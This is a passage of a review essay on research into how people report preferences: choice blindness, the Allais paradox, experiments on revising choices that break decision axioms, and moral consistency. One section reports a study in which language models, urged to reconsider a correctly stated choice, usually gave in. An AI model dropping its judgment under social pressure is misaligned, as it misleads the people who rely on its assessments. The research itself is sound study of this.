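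The study is small, and one result fits the explanation poorly. Women who gave reasons but still took a painting should have been as happy with it as women who took one without giving reasons, but they averaged −0.10, against 0.23. Perhaps listing a picture's faults makes even someone who keeps it like it a little less. With groups of 14 and 19, the difference may also be chance.

*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) reports two earlier experiments with similar results. In the first, students who analysed their reasons for liking strawberry jams agreed less with expert tasters than students who did not. The second compared students' preferences for college courses with expert opinion. Wilson and colleagues concede that agreement with experts is a poor test of what someone likes, which is why they measured later satisfaction with the posters.

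The women with the cat posters chose in line with their ratings about as closely as the control group did, so they evidently liked the cat when they said they did. Being asked to explain their preference had temporarily changed it. Armstrong keeps his questions short because he fears this effect, and half a page of writing per poster was enough to produce it. The drop in satisfaction was largest among women who had taken few art courses and close to zero among the rest. If values behave like preferences for posters, asking for reasons will distort people's answers most on subjects they have thought about least.

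### Defending an answer one did not give

In 2005 Petter Johansson and his colleagues published the first experiment on choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been switched. Participants chose which of two women's faces they found more attractive, then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead. According to the summary in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87% of the switches passed without comment at the time and 70% were still undetected at the end. Some participants praised features that only the face they had not chosen had.

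Other laboratories have found the same effect at varying rates. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that researchers have replicated it in various domains, and that people can come to like the rejected option better within seconds of the choice. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34% of switches between neutral faces and 18% of those between sad ones.

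People may have only a slight preference between two strangers' faces, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the trick on moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). Some people rated general principles and others rated current Swedish controversies. The original statements were on a slip of paper attached to the first page. When participants folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard and came off the page, revealing statements that meant the opposite. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that they should be allowed to. The experimenter had each person read out three answers, two of them reversed, and explain them.

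Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued for the opposite of their original view so clearly that three independent raters all agreed on which side they were on. People were more likely to correct a reversal when their rating had been stronger, which suggests that many of the missed reversals involved weak preferences. But weak preferences cannot explain all of them, because people also missed 31% of the reversals of ratings at the ends of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general did no better than the rest.

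Trust in the paper form probably explains some of the failure to correct altered answers. People are more familiar with ticking the wrong box than with questionnaires that change their answers. *Depolarizing American voters*, a study of political opinions in the United States, offers indirect evidence. Participants corrected 12% of altered answers in an experiment that used a paper trick and 41% in a second experiment whose procedure was less like a magic trick. The study suggests that people given a paper form reason that they must either hold these views or have made several large mistakes. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including the number of altered answers, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

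Other people notice a switch and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer, which showed them the wrong picture in 8 of 30 trials. Participants objected to 56% of the switches. When the researchers later revealed the switches and asked which trials had been false, participants identified about five in six of the switches they had not objected to. Only 10 people objected to the first switch, though 31 later remembered it. Ten people never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Pupils widen with surprise, and participants' pupils widened at switches whether or not they mentioned them.

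When the pictures are faces, fewer of the unreported switches can be explained by people noticing them but staying silent. In a second experiment with 23 people, Grassi and colleagues found that participants could later identify only 29% of the switches they hadn't reported, although their pupils had again widened. The experiment also made switches easier to notice than Johansson's had, because it included eight of them and gave participants five seconds to look at each picture. So some choice blindness is probably real, and the 87% figure overstates it.

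It is also unclear how long the effects last. An earlier Swedish study reported that reversing people's political answers shifted their voting intentions. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no such shift in Argentina. Their participants were also less confident about altered answers than about genuine ones, even when they had not noticed the change, which suggests that they retained some of their original opinion.

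In choice blindness experiments, the experimenter secretly switches people's answers, and people often accept the wrong record and find arguments for it. A fluent defence of an opinion is therefore weak evidence that the person held it five minutes earlier. Choice blindness is often cited as evidence that people do not know what they want, but the experiments do not test whether the first answer was a false report, because an experimenter can count a switch as undetected only by treating that answer as the person's own.

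### Choice blindness in people who rate AI outputs

Developers who train chatbots on human ratings sometimes ask raters to justify their choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how reliable such justifications are. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and picked the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, the next page labeled the rejected answer as the one they had selected and asked them to explain why. Participants objected to 9% of these 200 switches, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had picked a passable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant was then shown the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

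The 91% of switches counted as undetected include some doubtful cases. Language models coded the responses, and they counted a switch as detected only if the participant said outright that the answer on the page was not the one they had selected. Criticising the answer was not enough. Some participants wrote justifications that fitted their original choice, and 40% showed some awareness of the switches, in several cases only in the questionnaire at the end. Many of the pairs were also close to ties. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

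Wu's experiment mainly shows that written justifications are an unreliable safeguard, because a rater can write a sensible justification for an answer without having preferred it. Wu concludes more broadly that the ratings used to train chatbots depend partly on how the question is put, which goes beyond what the experiment supports. In ordinary rating work nobody switches the answers, and the developer stores the choice the rater made with both answers in view. Missing a switch does not show that this choice was wrong. The inconsistent repeat ratings described earlier are better evidence of such errors.

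Language models would have a different weakness as raters. Wu told 15 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost never accepted the false claim. But when Wu correctly stated a model's choice and then urged it to reconsider, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

### Reactions that people know about and disown

Implicit attitudes look like the hardest case for introspection. Psychologists measure them with tasks such as the Implicit Association Test, which compares how quickly a person sorts members of a group together with pleasant words and with unpleasant ones. The scores often poorly match what people say they think of the group, and many researchers took this to mean that people are unaware of their implicit attitudes.

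In *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2014), Adam Hahn and three colleagues asked participants to predict their scores on upcoming tests about five social groups. The predictions were surprisingly accurate, even when the researchers had told participants little about how the test worked, and they were better than general guesses about how most people respond would have been. Yet the participants' stated attitudes matched their scores as poorly as in earlier research.

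The usual mismatch need not come from ignorance. A person may know that she reacts less warmly to one group but leave this out when asked for her attitude, because she does not endorse the reaction. The test measures how quickly people make associations, which is quite different from what they want, but the same point applies to the father. He will say that he values evenings with his children, but if asked what he feels when a late request comes in, he may well say "relief". Both answers can be accurate, but he gives the second only if the question leaves room for his feelings.

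### Gut, deliberation and the "true" preference

When a person's first reaction and considered view disagree, either might be the real preference. Among 200 people in a survey reported in the supplement to *The Head, Heart, and Soul*, 56% said that a gut reaction best reveals what someone truly prefers, 30% said careful thought does, and 11.5% chose whatever is good or right.

Their judgments about particular cases follow a different pattern. In the main experiment, 1,199 people read about someone, or imagined themselves, facing a decision in which the gut favoured one option and the head the other. Some decisions were harmless, such as one about coffee, while others involved a bad act, such as taking a drug or stealing a sandwich. Participants rated whether the person truly preferred to do the act, on a scale where 4 meant no true preference and higher numbers meant wanting to do it. Ratings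 differed slightly depending on which side favoured the act, averaging 3.44 when the gut did and 3.18 when the head did. They differed much more depending on whether the act was bad, averaging 3.98 for harmless acts and 2.63 for bad ones.

Participants also said where the true preference came from, and in the cases with a bad act their answers crossed over:

| In the drug scenario | Credited the gut | Credited the head |
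|---|---|---|
| The gut favoured taking the drug | 35% | 46% |
| The head favoured taking the drug | 58% | 21% |

For the other three bad acts, participants were also more likely to count whichever side opposed the act as the true self. Only about a sixth of participants in the drug scenario said they had decided based on what was right, though the share was higher for the other bad acts.

An innocent explanation is that participants may believe, reasonably enough, that few people want to steal a sandwich, and then credit whichever side opposed it. The experiment cannot rule this out, because participants named the source only after rating the preference. But they also judged themselves more generously, rating their own wish to do the bad act at 2.31 on average and other people's at 2.95. Someone asked "What do you truly want, deep down?" will probably answer partly by saying what would be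 good. That answer is worth having, and may even deserve more weight than their conduct, but it is not a neutral report of their strongest desire.

### How a questioner should ask

The poster study is a reason to ask what a person prefers before asking why. Wilson and colleagues note that people who concentrate on their feelings without trying to explain them do not show the same disruption. A questioner could ask the father how he felt last Thursday at six and which evening of the week he would most like to have again, write the answers down, and only then ask for his reasons. The questioner still needs his reasons, because reflective equilibrium works by fitting principles to cases. If his preference changes after he gives them, the questioner should keep both answers and ask again some weeks later, when any effect of explaining himself has had time to fade.

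Questions about reasons should be specific. Morris and colleagues asked questions like "How much did the pay matter, compared with the journey?", and people answered them well. A general question such as "Why did you take the job?" invites guesses like those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers. Asking won't reveal influences that nobody would think to mention, such as the order of the options. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect of position by counting choices, and a questioner can look for similar effects by varying the order from person to person.

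Respondents also need a way to say that they have little or no preference, since forcing them to choose between near-equal options produces answers they will not recognise later as their own. It is better to ask separately for their first reaction and their considered view than to ask for their true preference, because they may answer that question by choosing whichever of the two seems more admirable.

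When a questioner reads answers back, people may notice an error without reporting it. Grassi's participants often saw that a picture was wrong but said nothing, because they thought they had made a mistake themselves or assumed the error was deliberate. A questioner should therefore repeat an answer in the person's own words, say that the record may contain mistakes, and ask directly whether it is correct. This is especially important for language models that conduct interviews, if they paraphrase what people tell them.

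The questioner should also keep the first answers, because people may not notice that they have changed their minds. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. Students who believed they had freely chosen to write the essay moved towards its view. When the experimenters asked these students what they had thought a week earlier, the students gave their new opinion.

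## Experiments that show people conflicts in their choices about risk

In choice blindness experiments, the experimenter creates the conflict by switching an answer. Economists have come closer to the proposal of questioning people about their values by finding two of a person's own choices that conflict, showing her both and letting her decide what to do. They mostly use gambles rather than moral questions because they have exact rules, called axioms, for determining which choices between gambles conflict. The best-known person to face such a conflict was a theorist whose choices had violated his own axiom.

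### Savage's revised choice

In May 1952, economists and statisticians met in Paris to discuss how people should choose under risk. The American statistician Leonard Savage presented axioms that he described as principles "nobody would like deliberately to contravene". Mongin (2019) recounts in *The Allais paradox* that the French economist Maurice Allais gave Savage some choice problems on the fringes of the conference, and Savage's answers violated his own theory. Allais later said that he asked about 20 questions over lunch and that every answer conflicted with Savage's axioms.

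The most famous of Allais's problems consists of two choices, one between A and B and the other between C and D. The prizes, in millions of francs, depend on which of 100 numbered tickets comes up:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B and D over C. This violates Savage's sure-thing principle, which states that if two options have the same outcome in some event, that event should not affect the choice between them. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they should not affect either choice. On the remaining tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who chooses A should also choose C.

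The conflict also shows up in the arithmetic of expected utility, which multiplies the utility u of each prize by its probability. Preferring A to B requires

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0)

Preferring D to C requires 0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0). Subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides gives the reverse of the previous inequality, so no set of utilities can satisfy both.

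For gambles described only by their probabilities, economists use a related axiom called independence. If a person prefers p to q, she should also prefer p to q when each is combined with the same third gamble r, so that she gets p or q with probability α and r otherwise. In Allais's problem, p is 100 million, q is a 10/11 chance of 500 million, and α is 0.11. The third gamble r, which has probability 0.89, is 100 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Mongin points out that independence and the sure-thing principle are not mathematically equivalent, though people at the conference often confused them. Applying independence here also assumes that a gamble whose prize is another gamble is equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall odds.

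Allais thought the common pattern was reasonable. A very prudent person may choose A because it is certain, then try for the larger prize when choosing between C and D because neither is certain. Allais also argued that the value of 11 winning tickets depends on whether the other 89 win too. He wanted to settle the question by finding out how rational people choose, so he polled decision theorists and students at an elite engineering school, using academic reputation as his test of who was rational.

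In a discussion reprinted as *Allais's paradox* (Savage, 2016), Savage admits that introspection about such cases makes the sure-thing principle look "normatively unsatisfactory", that is, a poor guide to how one ought to choose. But on reflection he reversed one of his preferences, and he wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error". He granted that preferences, being subjective, cannot be wrong in the ordinary sense, but he thought they could be wrong in a subtler sense.

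### Gilboa's test

Savage changed his first answer to fit his axiom, while Allais saw no error to correct. In 2010 the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed letting each person judge whether their own choice is irrational. Under his proposal, a choice is irrational for someone who would change it after hearing the conflict explained, and rational for someone who would keep it, even if theorists disagree.

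The test shows whether a choice is reflectively consistent. To apply it to the father who stays late at the office, a friend would point out that he stayed until eight last Thursday with no work to do. If he then starts leaving at five, staying was a mistake by his own standards. If he says that he likes the silence and keeps staying, it was not a mistake.

One flaw in this test is that someone who misunderstands the explanation will usually keep his choice and so pass. Gilboa describes a person who counts as rational for this reason. A participant may also fail without having changed her mind, because she revises her answer to please the questioner (a demand effect). Experiments therefore need to measure more than how many people revise their choices.

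### The early experiments

In the first of these experiments, published in 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business people a set of problems, including a version of Allais's, that tested five axioms. After choosing, each participant read two written answers, supposedly from other participants. The writer of one chose B and D and gave an argument like Savage's, and the writer of the other chose A and D and appealed to the value of certainty. Participants said which answer they preferred and why, went through the process again with small changes, and then discussed their choices with MacCrimmon in person.

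During the interviews, people moved towards the axiom. Mongin notes that MacCrimmon did not report how many of those who moved made choices that matched their stated reasons. An interviewer who means only to check that someone understands an argument can easily persuade them of it.

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky replaced the interview with a second round of choices. Their 29 participants chose, read an argument for the opposite choice, and chose again. In the second round, 17 of them chose as Allais would. The choices were hypothetical, and the group was so small that the result is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 41% to 75%. The study therefore doesn't prove that people reject Savage's axiom even when they understand it, although it is often cited as proof.

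Slovic and Tversky ran a second experiment that is harder to reconcile with this conclusion. Different participants rated the two arguments before choosing between the gambles. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher, yet their choices clearly followed expected utility. Perhaps people are freer to use an argument before they have chosen, because afterwards they read it as an attack on their choice. But that wouldn't explain why the second group rated one argument higher and acted on the other. Slovic and Tversky drew no overall conclusion, and Tversky turned to studying what people choose rather than what they should choose.

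### Two versions of the same question

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about how to invest for retirement. They presented the same choice in different forms, without arguing for or against an axiom. For example, one screen showed an investment as a series of chances, each leading to the next, and another gave only the final odds. Under the rule that such gambles are equivalent, a student should answer both screens the same way, but 26.1% of those who attended two sessions did not.

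The program then put the student's two answers on one screen. She could agree either that it made sense to make the same choice in both questions or that it made sense to make different ones. She could change one answer, both, or neither. The researchers had divided independence into six simpler axioms so that each screen showed an easy comparison, and they used only probabilities of 25% and 50%.

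Of the 275 students invited back two to four weeks later, 237 came. These students initially made 22.4% of the possible inconsistent pairs of choices, and 8.4% by the end of the second session. Circular preferences, like the stamp collector's, fell from 38.1% of those possible to 5.3%. The estimated random error in their answers fell by 70%, with no systematic change in how much risk they accepted. This is consistent with students correcting slips rather than learning to take more or less risk, although the estimate assumes that their underlying preferences obey expected utility.

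About half the pairs the researchers offered for revision were placebos, in which the student's answers already agreed. Students revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs and 1.9% of the placebos, so they were not changing answers carelessly or merely because someone had invited them to. But a student eager to look consistent would also change the mismatched answers and leave the matching ones alone, so the placebos do not rule out this kind of demand effect.

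Better evidence against a demand effect comes from the only axiom that the students broke as often at the end as at the beginning. Benjamin and colleagues call it "Irrelevance of Background Counterfactuals". Roughly, it requires people to ignore what they might have had when they choose between the options they do have. The students had the same chances to revise as for the other axioms, so if they had simply been trying to look consistent, their choices should have moved towards this axiom too.

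Benjamin and colleagues assume that reconsidered choices are closer than first choices to what a person would choose with full deliberation and no errors. Economists use the term "preference purification" for the search for such error-free preferences. The students' choices became more consistent in the experiment, but the results don't show whether those choices also became more the students' own, which is a philosophical question.

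### Asking people which rules they want

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people whether they accepted axioms in general, which the Cornell experiment did not do. Before seeing any gambles, 110 participants at Ohio State University saw each axiom as a rule, drawn as a diagram of coloured circles standing for unknown gambles. They could either have the rule applied to a later choice or make that choice themselves, and the choice might determine what they were paid. They accepted the rule about 85% of the time.

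Participants also saw control rules, each the reverse of a real axiom. One was that if A is preferred to B and B to C, then C is preferred to A. Participants accepted the control rules only about 10% of the time, so they were not agreeing to everything. Yet people who had accepted an axiom broke it in 30% of their choices, compared with 24% for those who had declined it, a difference that could be due to chance.

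Whenever a participant's gambles conflicted with a rule she had accepted, the program showed her both. She could change her gambles, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. The results varied greatly from rule to rule:

| Rule | Requirement | Changed gambles to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Choose the same way every time | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you take A from A, B and C, take A from A and B | 78% | 2% | 19% |
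| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | Changing a part that both gambles share does not change the choice | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | Mixing both gambles with the same third one does not change the choice | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | Take the gamble with the better chance of reaching every prize level | 29% | 21% | 49% |

People changed their gambles in 47% of all 468 conflicts and dropped the rule in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, as Savage thought his own violation was. But these totals combine very different rules, and independence, the rule Savage and Allais argued over, did poorly. Branch independence is closest to what Allais's gambles test, and its 55% figure comes from only 22 conflicts.

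The figures for dominance suggest that Gilboa's worry about misunderstanding is justified. Dominance was the most popular rule, accepted by 90% of participants, but they left half of the conflicts unresolved when their choices broke it. Many of them probably didn't see how the rule applied, since it is hard to believe that so many people would, on reflection, knowingly keep both a rule against taking worse odds and a choice that violated it. The three rules people followed least often when revising are also the three that involve combining or comparing probabilities in more complicated ways.

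Some participants may also have left conflicts alone because they were tired. Participants left 31% of conflicts alone the first time they faced a given rule and 40% the last time, although this difference could be chance. In another version, people had to pay a dollar to choose for themselves. They accepted more rules and so faced more conflicts, and the share they left alone rose from 33% to 65%.

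Nielsen and Rehbeck then tested independence alone on 500 people online. When people's choices between gambles conflicted with independence, they changed their choices in 31% of cases and dropped the rule in 24%. For people who had accepted the reverse of independence, an absurd rule, the figures were 31% and 22%, so they changed their choices to fit it as often as people who had accepted independence. Either respect for independence had little to do with these revisions, or many participants could not tell the two rules apart.

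### Hearing the case for the other side

In 2024, the economists Humphrey and Kruse reused Slovic and Tversky's design with 147 participants and real money. Each participant made 30 choices, two of which formed an Allais problem, shown as a strip of 100 lottery tickets. Those who had broken the sure-thing principle then read an argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read an argument for Allais's pattern. The instructions described the arguments as the views of some economists and stressed that nobody had to follow them. Participants then made the two Allais choices again.

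Before reading the arguments, 60 people broke the principle, and afterwards 61 did, so the share stayed near 41%. At first the violations ran in both directions in broadly similar numbers, but afterwards 50 people chose the safe gamble and then the risky one, as Allais would, and only 11 did the reverse. Of the 60 people who had read Savage's argument, 32 (53.3%) switched to obeying the principle. Of the 87 who had read Allais's, 31 (35.6%) switched to his pattern.

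Humphrey and Kruse conclude that Allais's argument was more persuasive, because 31 people switched from obeying the principle to Allais's pattern and only 16 switched the other way. But many more people started out obeying the principle than started with Allais's pattern. The published counts imply that between 33 and 42 people started with Allais's pattern, so Savage's argument converted between 38% and 48% of them, compared with 35.6% for Allais's argument. Savage's argument converted an even higher share of the people who started with the reverse pattern, 16 out of between 18 and 27.

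Humphrey and Kruse gave participants no argument for the reverse pattern because they knew of none, and they acknowledge that this may have helped Allais's pattern to emerge. Their results suggest that people readily give up a violation when they can find no reason for it, but are more evenly divided when there is an argument for it. The experiment also had no group that chose again without reading anything. Some people answer the same question differently the second time, so it is unclear how many of the 63 switches would have happened without the arguments.

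Random error probably does not fully explain Allais's pattern. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues used a method designed to separate preferences from random error without assuming any particular theory of choice. In new experimental data, they found a systematic preference for the pattern beyond what error could explain.

In a further experiment published in 2025, Humphrey and Kruse again found that violations of independence persisted after people had read the arguments. They also criticised Nielsen and Rehbeck for offering revisions only to people who had accepted a rule and then broken it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's analysis therefore leaves out the clearest example of a deliberate violation, which is someone who rejects a rule from the start, breaks it and sees nothing to correct.

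### Only some of the axioms

Many researchers have treated Nielsen and Rehbeck's conclusion as general. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, examined 86 papers citing the experiment and found that 55 used it as evidence that violations are mistakes or that people want to correct them. They then reanalysed the original data, giving each axiom equal weight and accounting for the correlation between choices made by the same person.

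The reanalysis tested whether people changed their gambles to fit a real axiom more often than to fit its reverse. They did for independence of irrelevant alternatives and for transitivity. The difference was not statistically reliable for the other four axioms, although Nielsen and Rehbeck's own method would also show a reliable difference for branch independence. The reanalysis's result for the independence axiom agrees with Humphrey and Kruse's.

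Bayle and colleagues go too far when they say that people do not see violations of the other four axioms as mistakes. People changed their gambles in 79% of the conflicts with consistency, the highest rate of all. The comparison with the reverse of that rule failed because hardly anyone had accepted the reverse, which left only seven conflicts with it. For independence, Bayle and colleagues suggest in one place that people reject the axiom and in another that people fail to recognise that they have broken it. Low rates of revision fit both explanations.

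Their own experiment tested the irrelevant-alternatives axiom on 451 Americans online. People who had accepted and broken the axiom corrected 21% of their violations on average, while those who had accepted and broken its reverse corrected 7%. The effect was real but much smaller than in the laboratory, where the same calculation gives 71% and 17%. About half the online participants had accepted the reversed axiom, compared with 12% in the laboratory. This suggests many were reading quickly, and it makes the 78% acceptance rate for the real axiom less impressive.

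### Counting people who never wanted the rule

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, redesigned the experiment to answer the critics. At the University of Bonn, 237 participants considered dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a more demanding form of consistency, but saw no reversed rules. The researchers called the axioms "choice assistants" to avoid suggesting that anyone ought to follow them. They also let every participant revise all relevant choices, including those that involved no conflict.

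They also chose gambles in which regret gives people a reason to break the axioms. In one pair, the better gamble gives a 20% chance of €30, a 42% chance of €9 and otherwise nothing. The worse gamble is the same except that the chance of €9 is only 38%. Dominance favours the better gamble. But a single random number determines the outcome of both, and on 20% of draws the better gamble pays nothing when the worse one would have paid €30. Someone who wants to avoid that regret might deliberately choose the worse gamble.

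The researchers counted a violation as a mistake if the participant corrected it and ended up endorsing the axiom, and as intentional if the participant kept breaking the axiom and ended up declining it. About a quarter of the 948 person-axiom combinations fell into one of these two groups, and roughly 70% of those were intentional. Among the participants who could be classified the same way across all four axioms, 55 broke them intentionally and 26 by mistake.

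Herweg and colleagues think this challenges the idea that people want to follow the axioms. But participants could be put in the "intentional" group for turning down the assistant, breaking the rule and then changing nothing, whereas they had to act to be put in the "mistake" group. In about 70% of the intentional cases, participants never changed their view of the assistant. Some of these people surely disagreed with the axiom. Others may have agreed with it but preferred to choose for themselves, or may not have wanted to revisit their earlier decisions.

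### Why the results differ

Much of the gap between the Ohio and Bonn results comes from whom each study counted. When Herweg and colleagues left out everyone who had declined a rule at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom, including from 45% to 13% for dominance. Nielsen and Rehbeck ask whether people who accept a rule want to be held to it, and many do, while Herweg and colleagues ask whether people who break a rule mind having broken it, including those who never accepted it and so have little reason to mind.

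The control rules may also have raised acceptance, since an axiom probably looks more sensible next to its own reverse and a few meaningless rules. Participants in Bonn, who saw only the real axioms, accepted them 61% of the time, against about 85% in Ohio. The drop was small for dominance (from 90% to 83%) and large for branch independence (from 82% to 40%). But the Bonn researchers also changed the explanations and the name of the rules, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from leaving out the control rules. Still, without control rules, an experimenter cannot tell whether participants accept an axiom or just tend to say yes.

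Herweg and colleagues showed another 112 people only the prizes and probabilities of the same gambles. This made regret harder to see, because people could not tell what the other gamble would have paid on the same draw. Nobody violated dominance any more, since the better odds were now obvious. But for the other three axioms, the share of violations that were intentional was about as high as before, so the earlier display's emphasis on regret does not explain why people persisted with them.

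Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants judged an abstract rule, while Humphrey and Kruse's read an argument about two gambles they had just chosen between. It is easy to accept a rule before seeing what you would have to give up to follow it. Benjamin and colleagues object that presenting a rule on its own already argues in its favour, and that Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants heard no argument against it. The older experiments support this objection. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues note in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2024), an earlier version of their paper, that people often found the argument for an appealing violation more persuasive than the argument for the axiom. However, the Cornell students looked at particular choices, heard no argument, and still moved towards most of the axioms, so concrete examples alone do not turn people against the axioms.

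The violations that people corrected were often hard to defend, such as the reverse pattern in Humphrey and Kruse's experiment. This may also explain why transitivity did well in Ohio. Bayle and colleagues observe that in two of the three transitivity tests one gamble was clearly better than the others, so a violation was probably a slip. People more often kept Allais's pattern and their concern with what might have been, both of which they could defend. The dominance results in Ohio are an exception, because people left many of those violations in place without any obvious reason to want them.

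Demand effects could push in either direction, depending on what participants think the experimenter believes. Humphrey and Kruse argue that if participants had simply obeyed, they would have followed both arguments equally often, which they did not. This rules out complete obedience but not partial obedience. Kruse's doctoral thesis (2022) includes a stronger test, in which some participants read only the argument against their own choice and others read both arguments. The two groups were equally likely to switch, but participants who only wanted to obey should have switched less when the advice pointed both ways.

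Nielsen and Rehbeck's control rules, which reverse the axioms, give a rough estimate of how readily people defer to a rule. In the laboratory, when people's gambles conflicted with a reversed rule they had accepted, they changed the gambles to fit the rule 20% of the time, compared with 47% for the real axioms. Roughly 20 of those 47 percentage points could therefore reflect a general willingness to defer to rules, though the few people who accept reversed rules may be unusually willing to do so.

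In their online experiment, the researchers also measured how readily participants stop to think, using questions that have a tempting wrong answer. Among participants who had broken independence, 36% of below-average scorers changed their gambles and 17% dropped the rule. Above-average scorers divided almost evenly between Savage's response, changing their gambles (27%), and Allais's, dropping the rule (30%). People who were more reflective or better understood the instructions were more likely to settle the conflict one way or the other.

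## Experiments that show people conflicts in their moral judgments

Researchers have no agreed axioms for moral judgments like those economists use. A researcher who wants to show people a conflict must either decide that two cases are alike or find a principle that people accept but violate in one of their own judgments. A participant can always object that the researcher has overlooked a difference.

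### Judging the same cases twice

In *Fallible but improvable*, Luptakova, Voorhoeve and Galizzi (2026) asked 1,313 people online to judge five pairs of moral cases on a six-point scale, and then to judge them all again. The researchers considered the cases in each pair morally equivalent, so they counted any difference between a participant's answers to the two cases as an inconsistency. They presented the experiment in July 2026 at the conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology.

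In the first round, people gave different answers to the two cases in 62% of the pairs. In the second, they closed the gap completely in 46% of these inconsistent pairs and narrowed it in another 17%. The gap stayed the same in 30% and widened in 7%. Much depended on how people saw the cases the second time:

| Second round | Gap closed | Gap unchanged | Average fall in a person's inconsistency |
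|---|---|---|---|
| Cases on separate screens | 38% | 37% | 23% |
| Cases side by side | 52% | 25% | 38% |
| Side by side, after looking at their first answers and saying whether these were consistent | 51% | 29% | 48% |

Seeing the two cases side by side clearly helped, but the explicit question about consistency may have added very little. The difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant, and it depends on how the changes are averaged. Both figures seem to be averages of each person's own percentage change, which gives a lot of weight to a few people who started with small gaps and ended with larger ones. The groups' average scores fell by 42% and 46%, so the two groups closed almost the same share of their gaps.

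Participants who acknowledged an inconsistency were more likely to reduce it. But some acknowledged one and left it in place, and others made their answers more consistent without acknowledging an inconsistency.

The improvement was more than chance. If people were only answering a little randomly, many pairs that differed the first time would match the second time, but other pairs that had matched would differ, and the total would stay about the same. Even with separate screens, the average inconsistency score fell from 5.11 to 3.68 out of a possible 25. People may, however, just have read more carefully the second time.

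Many of the inconsistencies were small. The published averages imply that the answers in an inconsistent pair differed by about 1.7 points out of a possible 5, so at least a third of these pairs must have differed by a single point, which is hardly a contradiction.

Demand effects are harder to rule out. The question about consistency makes the researchers' interest obvious, so participants who wanted to please them should have responded to it strongly, and they did not. But showing participants two cases on one screen already suggests that their answers should match. A useful control would be a moral version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's reversed axioms, with pairs of cases that differ in an important way. If people moved their answers closer together for those pairs too, they would be matching numbers rather than treating like cases alike.

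Both rounds also took place in one short online session, so the results don't show whether people kept their new judgments.

A participant who first answered 2 and 5 can close the gap by changing the answers to 2 and 2, 5 and 5, or 3 and 3. All three changes improve the score equally, though they express very different moral views, so a better score doesn't show that the new judgments are better than the old ones. They could be worse, as in an example from the essay *You're allowed to be inconsistent*. Carol says that a homeless person who steals $10,000 from a middle-class family should get five years in prison. When she is then asked about a rich banker who steals $10 million, she is inclined to say about ten years, but she remembers her first answer, feels she must be consistent, and says life. The essay calls this "false consistency" because Carol gives in to the pressure without examining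 her conflicting feelings. If the question about the banker had come first, she might have given him ten years and the homeless thief a few weeks, which would be just as consistent.

### When a principle conflicts with a case

Someone seeking reflective equilibrium can resolve a conflict between a principle and a judgment by changing either. Philipp Schönegger and Ben Grodeck tested which one people change, using population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. For example, a person might accept that a world with more total happiness is always better. This principle implies that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small population of very happy people. Many people who like the principle reject that conclusion.

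Schönegger and Grodeck (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Behaviour*, let participants endorse as many principles as they liked and then asked them to judge particular cases. When a judgment conflicted with a principle they had endorsed, participants could revoke the principle, revise the judgment or leave the conflict unresolved. In the published version, *Concrete Over Abstract* (2022), which had 543 participants, people tended to favour their judgments about cases over the general principles.

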